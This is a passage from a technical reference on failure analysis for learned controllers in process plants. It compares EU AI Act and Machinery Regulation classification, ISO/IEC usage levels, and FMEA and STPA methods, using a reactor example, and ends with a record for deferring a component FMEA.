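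This is a useful start on a functional analysis, but it doesn't list what happens if the controller closes a valve too far, moves it late or leaves it where it is. Ten months later, the operator no longer made a decision in the process. The council's guidelines treat this as a significant change. If a misjudgement could cause serious injury, they allow a simple assessment when a person makes the decision, but normally require a full SIL assessment when the output goes straight to the plant.

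None of these accounts includes an FMEA of the version that controls the valves directly, though the companies may well have done one. The executive told Hydrocarbon Processing that they had verified the model by referring to the government guidelines, and a 2021 revision clarified how the reliability assessment relates to HAZOP and FMEA, according to the council's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. But the public record gives an outside engineer better support for the way the companies introduced the controller than for any claim about its failure modes.

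Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger scale at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal. The companies introduced them in three phases. As at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated their "reliability and validity", and it connected them to the plant's control system so that the existing safety functions would still apply, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

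No FMEA for Fadhili appears to be public, and an evaluation of reliability and validity may or may not include one. Fadhili needs some analysis of this kind more than Yokkaichi does, because agents that share an algorithm, a simulator and a means of coordination could all go wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions. The safety case would have to consider their worst combined commands.

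## Rules for learned controllers that perform no safety function

A learned controller with no safety function often falls outside the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. But even a controller that only saves steam can count as a safety component if its failure would put people in danger.

Suppliers of systems labelled high-risk will have to manage the risks, document the design, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties, which will now begin on 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment.

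### Purpose and consequence

The delay came with a new definition of "safety component". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a component qualifies if it meets either of two tests. The purpose test covers components meant to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The consequence test covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever their purpose.

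The supplier sets the controller's purpose, but a disclaimer may not settle what that purpose is. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), regulators would look for it in the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing for businesses, adds that restricting high-risk uses in the terms of use is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A vendor that advertises its controller as a way to prevent overheating would struggle to claim that it is only an optimiser.

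For the consequence test, the European Commission counts wrong outputs, loss of function, gradual drift and late commands as failures. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and a purely financial loss does not count. In an example similar to the reactor case, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst results of its failure would be a cold house or a higher bill.

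The 2026 amendment narrowed the law less than its stated aim suggests. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, so they added Article 6(1a), which exempts AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience and similar tasks. But under Article 6(1b), any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component.

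The definition mentions property but paragraph 6(1b) does not, so it is unclear whether the exemption for optimisers covers a controller whose failure could wreck an unattended unit but could not injure anyone. The supplier might claim the exemption, while a regulator might reply that a function able to wreck the unit is not "non-safety related".

The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, but the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May, quote the old definition. According to Legal 500, the consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by late 2026. The final version will not be binding. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

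### The reactor controller under the product rules

The learned controller in the reactor exists to finish batches quickly, so it does not meet the purpose test. It would meet the test if the owners relied on it for protection, for instance if they assumed in the risk analysis that it would cut the feed before the trip had to act.

Such a change could also shift legal responsibility. A company that gives an existing AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes over the supplier's duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the original supplier must then tell the company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A plant operator that might later want credit for its controller should therefore ask for the failure modes before signing the contract.

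The consequence test is harder to apply because it is unclear how much weight to give the trip. The gas appliance example suggests that the whole design matters, including its protection. On that reading, the controller is not a safety component if the trip can protect against anything the controller does. Carmakers have to rate a malfunction as if no monitor existed, but the Commission's draft sets no such rule.

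However, the European Commission also describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, and it cites the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A controller backed by a trip can raise that probability by placing more demands on the trip. A regulator could reasonably accept a controller that rarely needs the trip and object to one that needs it every month, but neither the Act nor the draft specifies an acceptable frequency.

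The draft lists "system architecture, failure modes and effects" as the key evidence for the consequence test. This is the AI Act's most direct link to the decision to defer an FMEA. A team can explain why the controller is not a safety component if it has listed the controller's wrong outputs and checked each one against the trip. Without that work, it can offer only its opinion. Nothing in the draft suggests that the evidence must go down to the level of circuit cards, so a component FMEA could still wait.

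The consequence test also leaves a gap for learned controllers because it covers only a "failure or malfunctioning". When the reactor's network learned to run hotter batches, the demand rate rose, but the owners could argue that nothing had failed. A regulator might answer that a command bringing the tank needlessly close to its limit is an incorrect output, which the draft counts as a failure. Companies can avoid this argument by writing down the permitted operating range in advance, so that operating outside it is a malfunction by definition.

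Under these rules, even a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product covered by certain EU laws and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. EU pressure equipment law requires this assessment for many vessels with dangerous contents. The European Commission would include AI that a company supplies as an add-on, a software update or a remote service, so running a network on a separate computer would not by itself exempt it.

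But a process plant is often not a product in this sense. EU pressure equipment law does not cover the assembly of equipment on a user's site under the user's own responsibility. If the owners bought the vessel and later connected a learned controller to it themselves, the controller may never have been a component of a regulated product. It could then fall outside the high-risk category, while an identical controller sold as part of a packaged reactor might fall inside it, even though their commands are equally dangerous.

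The high-risk duties apply to a controller that was on the market or in service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council do not explain whether retraining a network counts as a significant design change, but an engineer would have good reason to treat it as one.

A high-risk system also stays in that category if an operator approves each command. Legal 500 reports that the draft requires human oversight of high-risk systems and does not treat it as a reason to classify them lower. The Yokkaichi controller's move from advising operators to working the valves was a significant change under the Japanese guidelines, but would not by itself have changed its classification in Europe.

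### Critical infrastructure

A separate part of the AI Act covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description, but an ordinary process controller does not, because the process cannot run without it.

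The recital would therefore exclude most non-safety controllers, however harmful their failures. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the definition of a safety component has no such limit. The Commission's draft seems to take a similar approach to the recital. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft requires a system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. The operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign under another EU law, so the same AI system can be high-risk at one company and not at another.

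This part of the Act does not cover the reactor because chemical production is not on the list. It might cover a similar controller on a boiler that supplies a district heating network, if its operator is a critical entity.

The Commission's examples don't all follow the recital. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's help site, classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, although a busy junction can hardly function without its lights. The stated reasons include the accidents, gridlock and blocked ambulances that a malfunction would cause. An AI system that recognises overweight vehicles on weak bridges fits the recital better, because the bridge works without it. The page compares that system to an emergency button.

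Two of the excluded examples resemble the argument for deferring an FMEA. The AI Act Service Desk excludes a tool that forecasts electricity demand because other equipment handles the core safety functions, and one that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because the existing safety systems "remain independently operational". This is encouraging for a controller with a separate trip, but both tools only give people information. A traffic analysis system is excluded partly because it does not directly trigger any change in the traffic. None of the excluded physical infrastructure systems opens and closes valves by itself, so an operator who relied on these examples for a learned boiler controller would be going further than the Commission has.

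The examples also include fine distinctions. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not when a person checks the anomalies and the system only informs that person's decision. A forecasting tool whose errors could affect grid stability is also not high-risk, because it lacks a direct link to harm.

### The Machinery Regulation

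The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A motor-driven stirrer would normally count as machinery, so the regulation could apply to part of the reactor. The regulation has separate rules for safety components that use machine learning and for control systems in general.

The regulation lists products that a manufacturer must submit to an outside assessor, known as a notified body, instead of certifying them alone. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, although the assessor then examines only those systems. A learned controller that performs no safety function is not on the list, even if its failure could be fatal.

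The rules for control systems depend on consequences and have no exemption for non-safety controllers. Manufacturers must design every control system so that faults in its hardware or logic do not lead to hazardous situations. Presumably a separate trip is an acceptable way to achieve this, but the manufacturer first has to know which faults could occur. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy must meet further requirements:

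- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

Only the requirement to record data is limited to safety functions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards foreseeable from how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. Learning must not change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation. For the reactor, this would rule out a network that could raise the trip's temperature limit.

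The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in service. It less clearly covers one that engineers trained on a simulator and then froze, because that network's behaviour no longer changes once it is in the plant. A frozen network can still respond unpredictably to unfamiliar conditions, so a manufacturer would be wise to meet the extra requirements anyway, which add little burden if the controller's outputs already have hard limits.

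An owner who adds a learned controller to an old machine may take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the manufacturer had not planned for the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective devices that involve modifying its safety controls. Replacing a temperature controller would not usually meet these conditions, but it might if the new controller works so close to the limit that the existing trip is no longer adequate.

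In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council also removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. The Commission's draft ties that status to the regulation's list of products that need special assessment. A learned controller on a machine outside the list would not be high-risk, even if its failure endangered people. The general rules for control systems would still apply to it.

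### Usage levels in the international standards

Engineers outside Europe, and many inside it, will look to international standards first. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The reactor's trip and learned controller are an example of the third.

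The report assigns each use of AI to a usage level. The reactor examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make automatic decisions | A network that decides when to close the trip's valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make automatic decisions | A network that looks for drift in the trip's sensor and alerts a technician |
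| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety-related system, with the same division | A network that helps engineers choose the trip's temperature limit |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network that sets the coolant and feed valves |
| D | Not part of the safety function, and unable to affect it because of separation and limits on its behaviour | A network that predicts the plant's electricity bill |

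Level C is a useful category for controllers that have no safety function but still affect safety. The reactor's network is not connected to the trip's wiring, but it influences how often the trip has to act and how fast the temperature is rising when it does. IEC 61508 similarly sets conditions for any controller whose failures place demands on the safety layer.

A team might prefer to claim level D, which brings no safety requirements specific to AI. That claim would require control over the network's behaviour as well as separate sensors and wiring. Fixing the target temperature and putting a hard limit on the feed would strengthen the claim. But level C seems more accurate as long as a bad command can cause a demand on the safety system.

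The report also sorts AI techniques into three groups: those that fit existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A large neural network is unlikely to be in the first group. This would be a serious obstacle to using one as the trip, and it is one reason to keep the trip conventional.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and imposes no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry. ISO/IEC does not appear to have published any part by October 2026, so TR 5469 is still the version to use.

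ISO/IEC's scope statement for the proposed guidance part covers the same three uses of AI, including conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. A related ISO/IEC proposal adds general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, and specific details on machine learning. Neither scope statement mentions the usage levels, so a company that writes "level C" into its procedures now should be ready to revise them.

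### Guidance for operators and nuclear plants

The most prominent official advice on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner cybersecurity agencies in several other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to consider whether AI is the right tool, keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and make sure the process can continue safely when the AI fails. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

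This advice is voluntary, and operators can apply it to a controller whether or not it has a safety function. For the reactor, it would mean deciding in advance what takes over when the network stops or malfunctions, and making sure the operators can still run the plant by hand. The advice contains no equivalent of a failure rate or a safety integrity level, so it complements the safety standards but cannot replace them.

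The closest counterpart in nuclear power is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which the Canadian, British and American regulators published in September 2024. In it, the regulators tie the care that an AI system needs to the consequences of its failure and to how much it can do without a person. A learned feedwater controller would deserve close attention on both counts, even with no safety classification, since the American review of control systems found that feedwater faults could overfill a steam generator within minutes. The paper sets out principles and does not change any licensing rule.

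### Function or consequence

A test based on function is easy to apply because a company can find the answer in its own design documents, but the company can also influence that answer by how it describes the product. A test based on consequence is harder to evade, but it requires some knowledge of how the controller fails. The table compares how the texts apply to a learned reactor controller that has a separate trip system.

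| Text | Status in late 2026 | What decides | The reactor's learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, regulated products | In force, with duties from 2 August 2028 | Function or consequence, and outside assessment of the product | Probably not high-risk if a functional analysis shows that the trip can handle its failures |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | In force, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Mainly function | Outside, because chemical production is not on the list |
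| Machinery Regulation, special assessment | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Function | No special assessment on account of the controller |
| Machinery Regulation, control systems | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Consequence | Must not create hazardous situations, where it controls machinery |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, without requirements | Function, then influence on the safety function | Level C |
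| Cybersecurity agencies' principles | Published, voluntary | Mainly consequence | Needs a safe fallback and human responsibility |

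## What to analyse early and what can wait

Most of these rules leave engineers to decide how much failure analysis a learned controller needs and when to do it. Both decisions depend on what information each analysis requires and how long its results stay valid.

### Wrong outputs, whatever their cause

A functional FMEA suits a learned controller because it starts with the controller's commands and doesn't require an explanation of how the network chose them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on machine learning in cars, argues for this approach. Machine learning brings new faults, such as a flawed training set, but they all lead to one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most ordinary software fails the same way, so the paper concludes that existing advice on failure analysis still applies.

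A functional FMEA of a trained system needs neither code review nor automated code analysis, though it does not show how often a wrong output will occur. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, seem to disagree when they write, for US Navy safety engineers, that current methods cannot analyse a trained system. But they mean code review and automated code analysis, which show how ordinary software will behave in a given situation.

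They advise reducing the software's control over anything dangerous. The US military's system safety standard requires code-level analysis for software with the most control over a catastrophic hazard, and that analysis is probably impossible for a neural network. Software with less authority and a redundant safeguard doesn't need it. A learned controller protected by a safety trip is already in roughly that position, but a team that later widens the controller's authority could make code-level analysis necessary again.

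The team also has to decide what counts as a wrong command. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the results of a learned component will generally be "erroneous" because learning is statistical. A coolant command 2% away from the ideal is an error in this sense, but it hardly affects the reactor. The team could instead call a command wrong if it would take the tank outside 140 to 160 °C or let more than 300 kg of unreacted feed build up.

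The entries in this table are illustrative and use the reactor's earlier heating rates.

| Wrong output | Effect | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck: coolant valve stays half open as the reaction speeds up | Temperature climbs | Trip closes the feed at 180 °C | Feed already in the tank reacts with too little cooling |
| Too high: full coolant flow during feeding | Tank stays cold and unreacted feed builds up | None, because the trip responds only to heat | Tank may overflow, or react violently when it warms up |
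| Too low: coolant valve shuts | Temperature rises by about 2 °C per minute | Trip acts with minutes to spare | Feed already in the tank reacts without cooling |
| Late: coolant follows the feed by several minutes | Temperature overshoots in every batch | Trip | Frequent overshoots raise the demand rate |
| Oscillating: coolant valve swings open and shut | Feed builds up in cold spells and reacts in warm ones | Trip, if its limit allows for the extra feed | Average temperature looks normal to the operators |
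| Two together: coolant shut and feed fully open | Temperature rises by up to 15 °C per minute | Trip, if a plate in the feed line limits the flow | Without the plate, the trip is ten seconds too slow |

In four of the six rows, the remaining danger comes from feed already in the tank, which the temperature trip does not measure. A second trip that stops the feed whenever the tank is too cold to react would deal with the danger in the second row and help with that in the fifth. It could use the existing trip's sensor, so it would cost little at this stage. The heater would have to be strong enough to reach the required temperature, or operators might bypass the new trip, as operators at Bayer bypassed theirs.

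The team has to add the last row deliberately, because an FMEA normally considers one cause at a time (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, 2017).

### Unsafe commands when nothing has failed

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous, even if every part works. The engineer Nancy Leveson has developed it since 2004, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). In STPA, an accident counts as a failure to keep a process under control, whether because a part broke or because working parts interacted badly.

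The analysts first name the accidents they want to prevent and draw the control loops, showing who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back. Next, they look for four kinds of unsafe control action, which Sulaman and colleagues list. For the command that opens the reactor's coolant valve, these might be:

- The controller does not send the command when the reaction starts, and the tank overheats.
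- It sends the command when that is unsafe, for instance while feed is entering a tank that is already cold.
- It sends the command too late, after the reaction has sped up.
- It stops the coolant too soon, while the tank still holds unreacted feed.

The first three resemble rows in the FMEA table. The fourth reveals a new problem, because the feed valve is already shut at the end of a batch. If the temperature then climbs to 180 °C, the trip's command to close the valve has no effect and the reaction continues.

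The analysts then work out how this could happen. Suppose training rewarded the network for saving coolant, and every simulated batch finished reacting within 20 minutes of the last feed. In the plant, a weak batch of catalyst leaves some feed unreacted after 20 minutes. The temperature is falling, as it does at the end of a normal batch, so the network cuts the coolant, as it learned to do. The sensor and computer are both working correctly.

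The team can then build a requirement into the plant that the coolant must keep flowing until a measurement confirms that the reaction is complete. Something other than the network must enforce this. The team might also have the trip open a second coolant valve, so that the trip can still act when the feed is off.

A functional FMEA might have found the same problem if the team had considered "coolant too low" separately for each phase of the batch. But STPA has "stopped too soon" as one of its standard prompts, so a tired analyst is less likely to skip it.

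### How the findings compare

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis with 21 students, in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, or an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each analysis produced.

| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Mean time |
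|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced about 36% more requirements, so it produced slightly more requirements per hour. The first column adds up to 100%, so it seems to show each method's share of everything the students reported, which leaves out anything all three methods missed. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and each method had only three trials. Each task had a fixed limit of two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time.

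Sulaman and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they applied FMEA and STPA to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, and 13 of the FMEA hazards matched STPA hazards. The paper's diagram shows nine hazards that only STPA found, but its detailed list has 11, because two broad STPA hazards each cover two from the FMEA.

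Each method missed something important. Only the FMEA found that the switch between automatic and manual braking could fail in either direction, and it gave both failures a risk score of 80 out of 125, among the highest in its table. STPA was the only method to find that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason, and it gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing messages. A different person did each analysis, so some of the differences may reflect the analysts rather than the methods.

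The largest counts come from *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2019), a US government study of hybrid cars. For the simplest of three designs, a functional FMEA produced 30 failure modes with 90 potential causes, while STPA produced 95 unsafe control actions with 1,104 causal factors. For the most complex design, the FMEA produced 47 failure modes with 133 potential causes, and STPA produced 140 unsafe control actions with 1,785 causal factors.

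The two methods count different things, so STPA did not necessarily find 12 times as many dangers. A long list also takes longer to review and makes an important entry easier to overlook. Becker and colleagues combined the results of both methods in their safety requirements and did not judge either method better.

Together, these studies moderately support using both. For the reactor, the team could start with the six rows and then apply STPA to the feed and coolant commands. The extra work is manageable because there are only two valves.

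### What a component FMEA can still show

A component FMEA of a learned controller covers the equipment around the network: the computer, its power supply, the sensors, the input and output cards, and the software that prepares the readings. The team does not need a row for every artificial neuron. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* points out that when a neuron's connections change at random during operation, the cause is an ordinary fault in the underlying software.

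The path that data takes to the network deserves particular attention. Suppose the network receives temperatures as numbers from 0 to 1, which stood for 100 to 200 °C in the old version. Engineers retrain it with a range of 100 to 180 °C but leave the old conversion file on the plant's computer. A tank temperature of 160 °C then reaches the network as 0.6, which the new version was trained to treat as 148 °C. The network therefore cuts the coolant, although the sensor and the computer both work and the network passed all its tests.

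An FMEA row for "conversion file does not match the network" would catch this mismatch. A simple remedy is to install the two files as one package and prevent the computer from starting if their version numbers differ. Rows for frozen readings, swapped inputs and lost signals are also useful, because a network will calculate a command from almost any set of numbers.

A component FMEA cannot explain why a healthy network with correct readings issued a bad command. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) shows this limit. Its FMEA reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to "hardware failure", "unstable model" and "improper input", and describes hardware failures as fairly rare and very unlikely to go unnoticed. The team could divide "improper input" into many practical rows. But "unstable model" is as vague as the spacecraft entry "fails to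 meet its output requirements", and the team would have to test the network to add more detail.

The usual risk scores are also hard to justify for a new network. The medical paper rates how often each failure occurs, how severe it is and how easily it escapes detection, and combines the ratings into a risk priority number. Its occurrence scale runs from less than 0.01% to more than 5%. Experts judge the ratings because good data are often lacking. For a network with no operating record, the occurrence rating would be little more than a guess, so the reactor team should rank its rows by severity and by the size of the gap.

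### Attempts to adapt the method

Researchers have also applied failure analysis to the process of building a learned system. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* recommends checking each engineering step for faults it could introduce. For the reactor, these faults might include a simulator that underestimates the heat of reaction, training data without any restarts, and a reward that ignores the liquid level. They can cause the bad commands that a component FMEA cannot explain, and the team can look for them before training begins.

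Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image model without changing either method. They examined how training data is prepared, how the model connects to other models, and how artists use it. With both methods, they found failures in these processes and interactions, although they had little information about the model itself. The six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours each, or about 60 to 72 hours in total.

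That figure excludes the preparation, which included three workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. The researchers also call the work illustrative and say they did not carry out a full analysis. The work is still useful evidence that a team can start without understanding the network, though an image generator is very different from a reactor.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which extends STPA to the development process and the detailed functions of a learned component. DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. The paper attributes this to the greater number of control actions DeepSTPA considers. For a small controller, a few questions about the simulator and the reward may give much of the benefit.

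The most recent proposal, "AI-FMEA" in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the operating loop, the conduct of an AI agent, and networks of agents and their governance. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. The first two levels fit the reactor well. The other two matter more for software agents with wide permissions, or for plants like Fadhili with several coordinated controllers. The paper is a perspective with three illustrative cases, so it does not establish that analysts find more failures with the four levels than with an ordinary FMEA.

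*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that people who apply FMEA to machine-learning models and datasets often lose sight of where in a project the technique belongs and what its results mean. This criticism is fair if a team fills in a table about the network alone and calls the plant safe, but it applies less to the six-row table, which traces each wrong output through the valves to the tank.

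### When to do the detailed work

Engineers who want to wait argue that a detailed analysis is wasted if the design changes. A learned controller's design may change every few months. Pan and colleagues write that the evidence for an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change. Early analysis can also miss faults that depend on design details, as IEC's example of the oscillating valve shows.

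The effort involved is another reason to delay analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that teams building machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA, which take a lot of time and depend on experienced specialists. The researchers still want hazard analysis to be part of developing any such product, and propose that language models do some of the work under human supervision.

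Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) found in *FMEA Builder* that language models could correctly generate over half of the key content of an FMEA for industrial equipment. Newer models may do better. A first draft that takes little effort weakens the argument for waiting, but an expert still has to find what is wrong or missing. Missing rows are harder to find than wrong ones because there is no entry to check.

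The argument against postponing analysis is that faults found late are expensive to fix. If the reactor team discovers during design that the controller and the trip share a temperature sensor, it can add a second sensor to the drawing. After construction, adding one may require a shutdown, a new opening in a pressure vessel, welding and another inspection. A team under pressure to restart might keep the shared sensor instead.

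The NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* says that preventing problems earlier in development makes a system safer and cheaper over its life. It also warns that connections inside digital systems are less obvious than wires and pipes, so a reviewer inspecting the finished plant may miss them. The document concerns nuclear safety systems, but a learned controller has the same kind of hidden connections.

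*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot project at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months analysing the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and the paper reports that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made with hindsight, about a service that was already running, so it suggests that early analysis helps but does not prove it.

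The study of hybrid cars is better evidence that early analysis can remain useful when the design changes. Of its 260 example safety requirements, 194 applied to all three designs, so a carmaker that did the analysis before choosing a design could have kept about three-quarters of the requirements whichever one it chose.

The dispute is easier to settle if the team asks which results a change would invalidate. Retraining the network does not alter the valves, so most of the six-row table stays valid, but it may invalidate everything the team has learned about how often the network goes wrong. The division below is a suggestion based on the cases above, not on a standard.

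| Analysis | When to start | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs and their effects | Before training | Keep, if the plant runs in the same range |
| Sensors, power and simulator shared with the trip | Before ordering the sensors | Check for new inputs or a new simulator |
| STPA of the feed and coolant commands | Before training | Review the causes, because the reward or data may have changed |
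| Component FMEA of the computer, cards and data path | After choosing the hardware | Keep the hardware rows and recheck the data path |
| Tests of the network's behaviour | After training | Repeat |
| Count of demands on the trip | From the first day of operation | Start a new count |

Only the component FMEA is worth postponing, and only until the hardware is known. The analyses in the first three rows take little effort to do early, while those in the last two cannot begin until there is a trained network.

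### A deferral record for the reactor

A deferral is easier to defend, and harder to forget, if the team writes down what would make it wrong. For the reactor, the record might begin like this:

- *Postponed:* the component FMEA of the network's computer, its input and output cards, and its wiring.
- *Already done:* the functional FMEA, the STPA of both commands, and the list of parts shared with the trip.
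- *Deadline:* before the network takes direct control of the valves. Until then, it only makes recommendations and an operator approves each one.
- *Owner:* a named control engineer, with the authority to take the network out of service.

The network does not get control of the valves until someone has done the FMEA, so the postponed analysis cannot be skipped unnoticed.

The main part of the record lists the assumptions that the deferral depends on. The reactor entries are this reference's synthesis, and the last column shows which ideas come from a source.

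| Assumption | Evidence | What reopens the record | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team knows the controller's dangerous outputs | Functional FMEA and STPA | Retraining, or a near miss that is not in the table | IEC 61508, third condition; the triggers are suggested |
| The trip acts in time for any pair of outputs | Simulation with the plate fitted, and timed tests of the trip | A new recipe, a higher target temperature, a larger plate or control of another valve | The bounding argument; the triggers are suggested |
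| No single fault disables both the controller and the trip | Sensors, power and wiring traced at the plant | A newly shared sensor, power supply or network connection | IEC 61508, fourth condition |
| No error in the simulator affects both | A separate calculation of the trip's limit | A new simulator, or a trip limit based on the old one | Suggested |
| The trip has to act no more than once a year | A log of every demand, with monthly tests of the trip | A second demand within 12 months | IEC's guidance on reviewing demands; the numbers are suggested |
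| The network in service is the one the team analysed | Version numbers of the network and its conversion file | Any change to either | Pan and colleagues on expiring evidence |

The assumption about the demand rate has the weakest evidence. A new network has no operating history to support a rate of one demand in ten years, so the record allows for one a year. At that rate, yearly tests of the trip would miss the target of at most one runaway in 2,000 years, but monthly tests would meet it, with one in about 2,800 years.

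Even an estimate of one demand a year is provisional until the plant has run for about three years without any, so the trigger for reopening the record is strict. If the true rate is one a year, there is a 26% chance of a second demand in any given year, so the team will sometimes reopen the record unnecessarily. If the true rate is three a year, the trigger has an 80% chance of revealing it within the first year. That warning justifies the meeting and engineering time needed to reopen the record.

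Two demands in a year would also suggest that the trip has moved into high-demand mode, which has stricter hardware requirements. The team could get an earlier warning, without waiting for the trip to act, by logging how often the tank passes 170 °C or how often a runtime monitor overrides the network.

The team can reopen the record without restarting the analysis. After retraining, it could run the old and new networks on the same plant data, examine every large difference between their commands, and repeat the simulations with the filter or monitor switched off. If a sensor becomes shared, the team needs to check immediately what happens when it fails, because sharing it may remove the independence that justified the deferral. If the controller is given wider authority, the team needs to add rows to the functional FMEA and recalculate the worst combination, which may be much worse than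 before.

The owner also has to decide what controls the reactor until the review is complete. For a new version of the network, the safest choice is usually to keep the old version or the conventional controller running. If the trip has just acted for the second time in a year, the old version may be the problem, so the conventional controller should take over.
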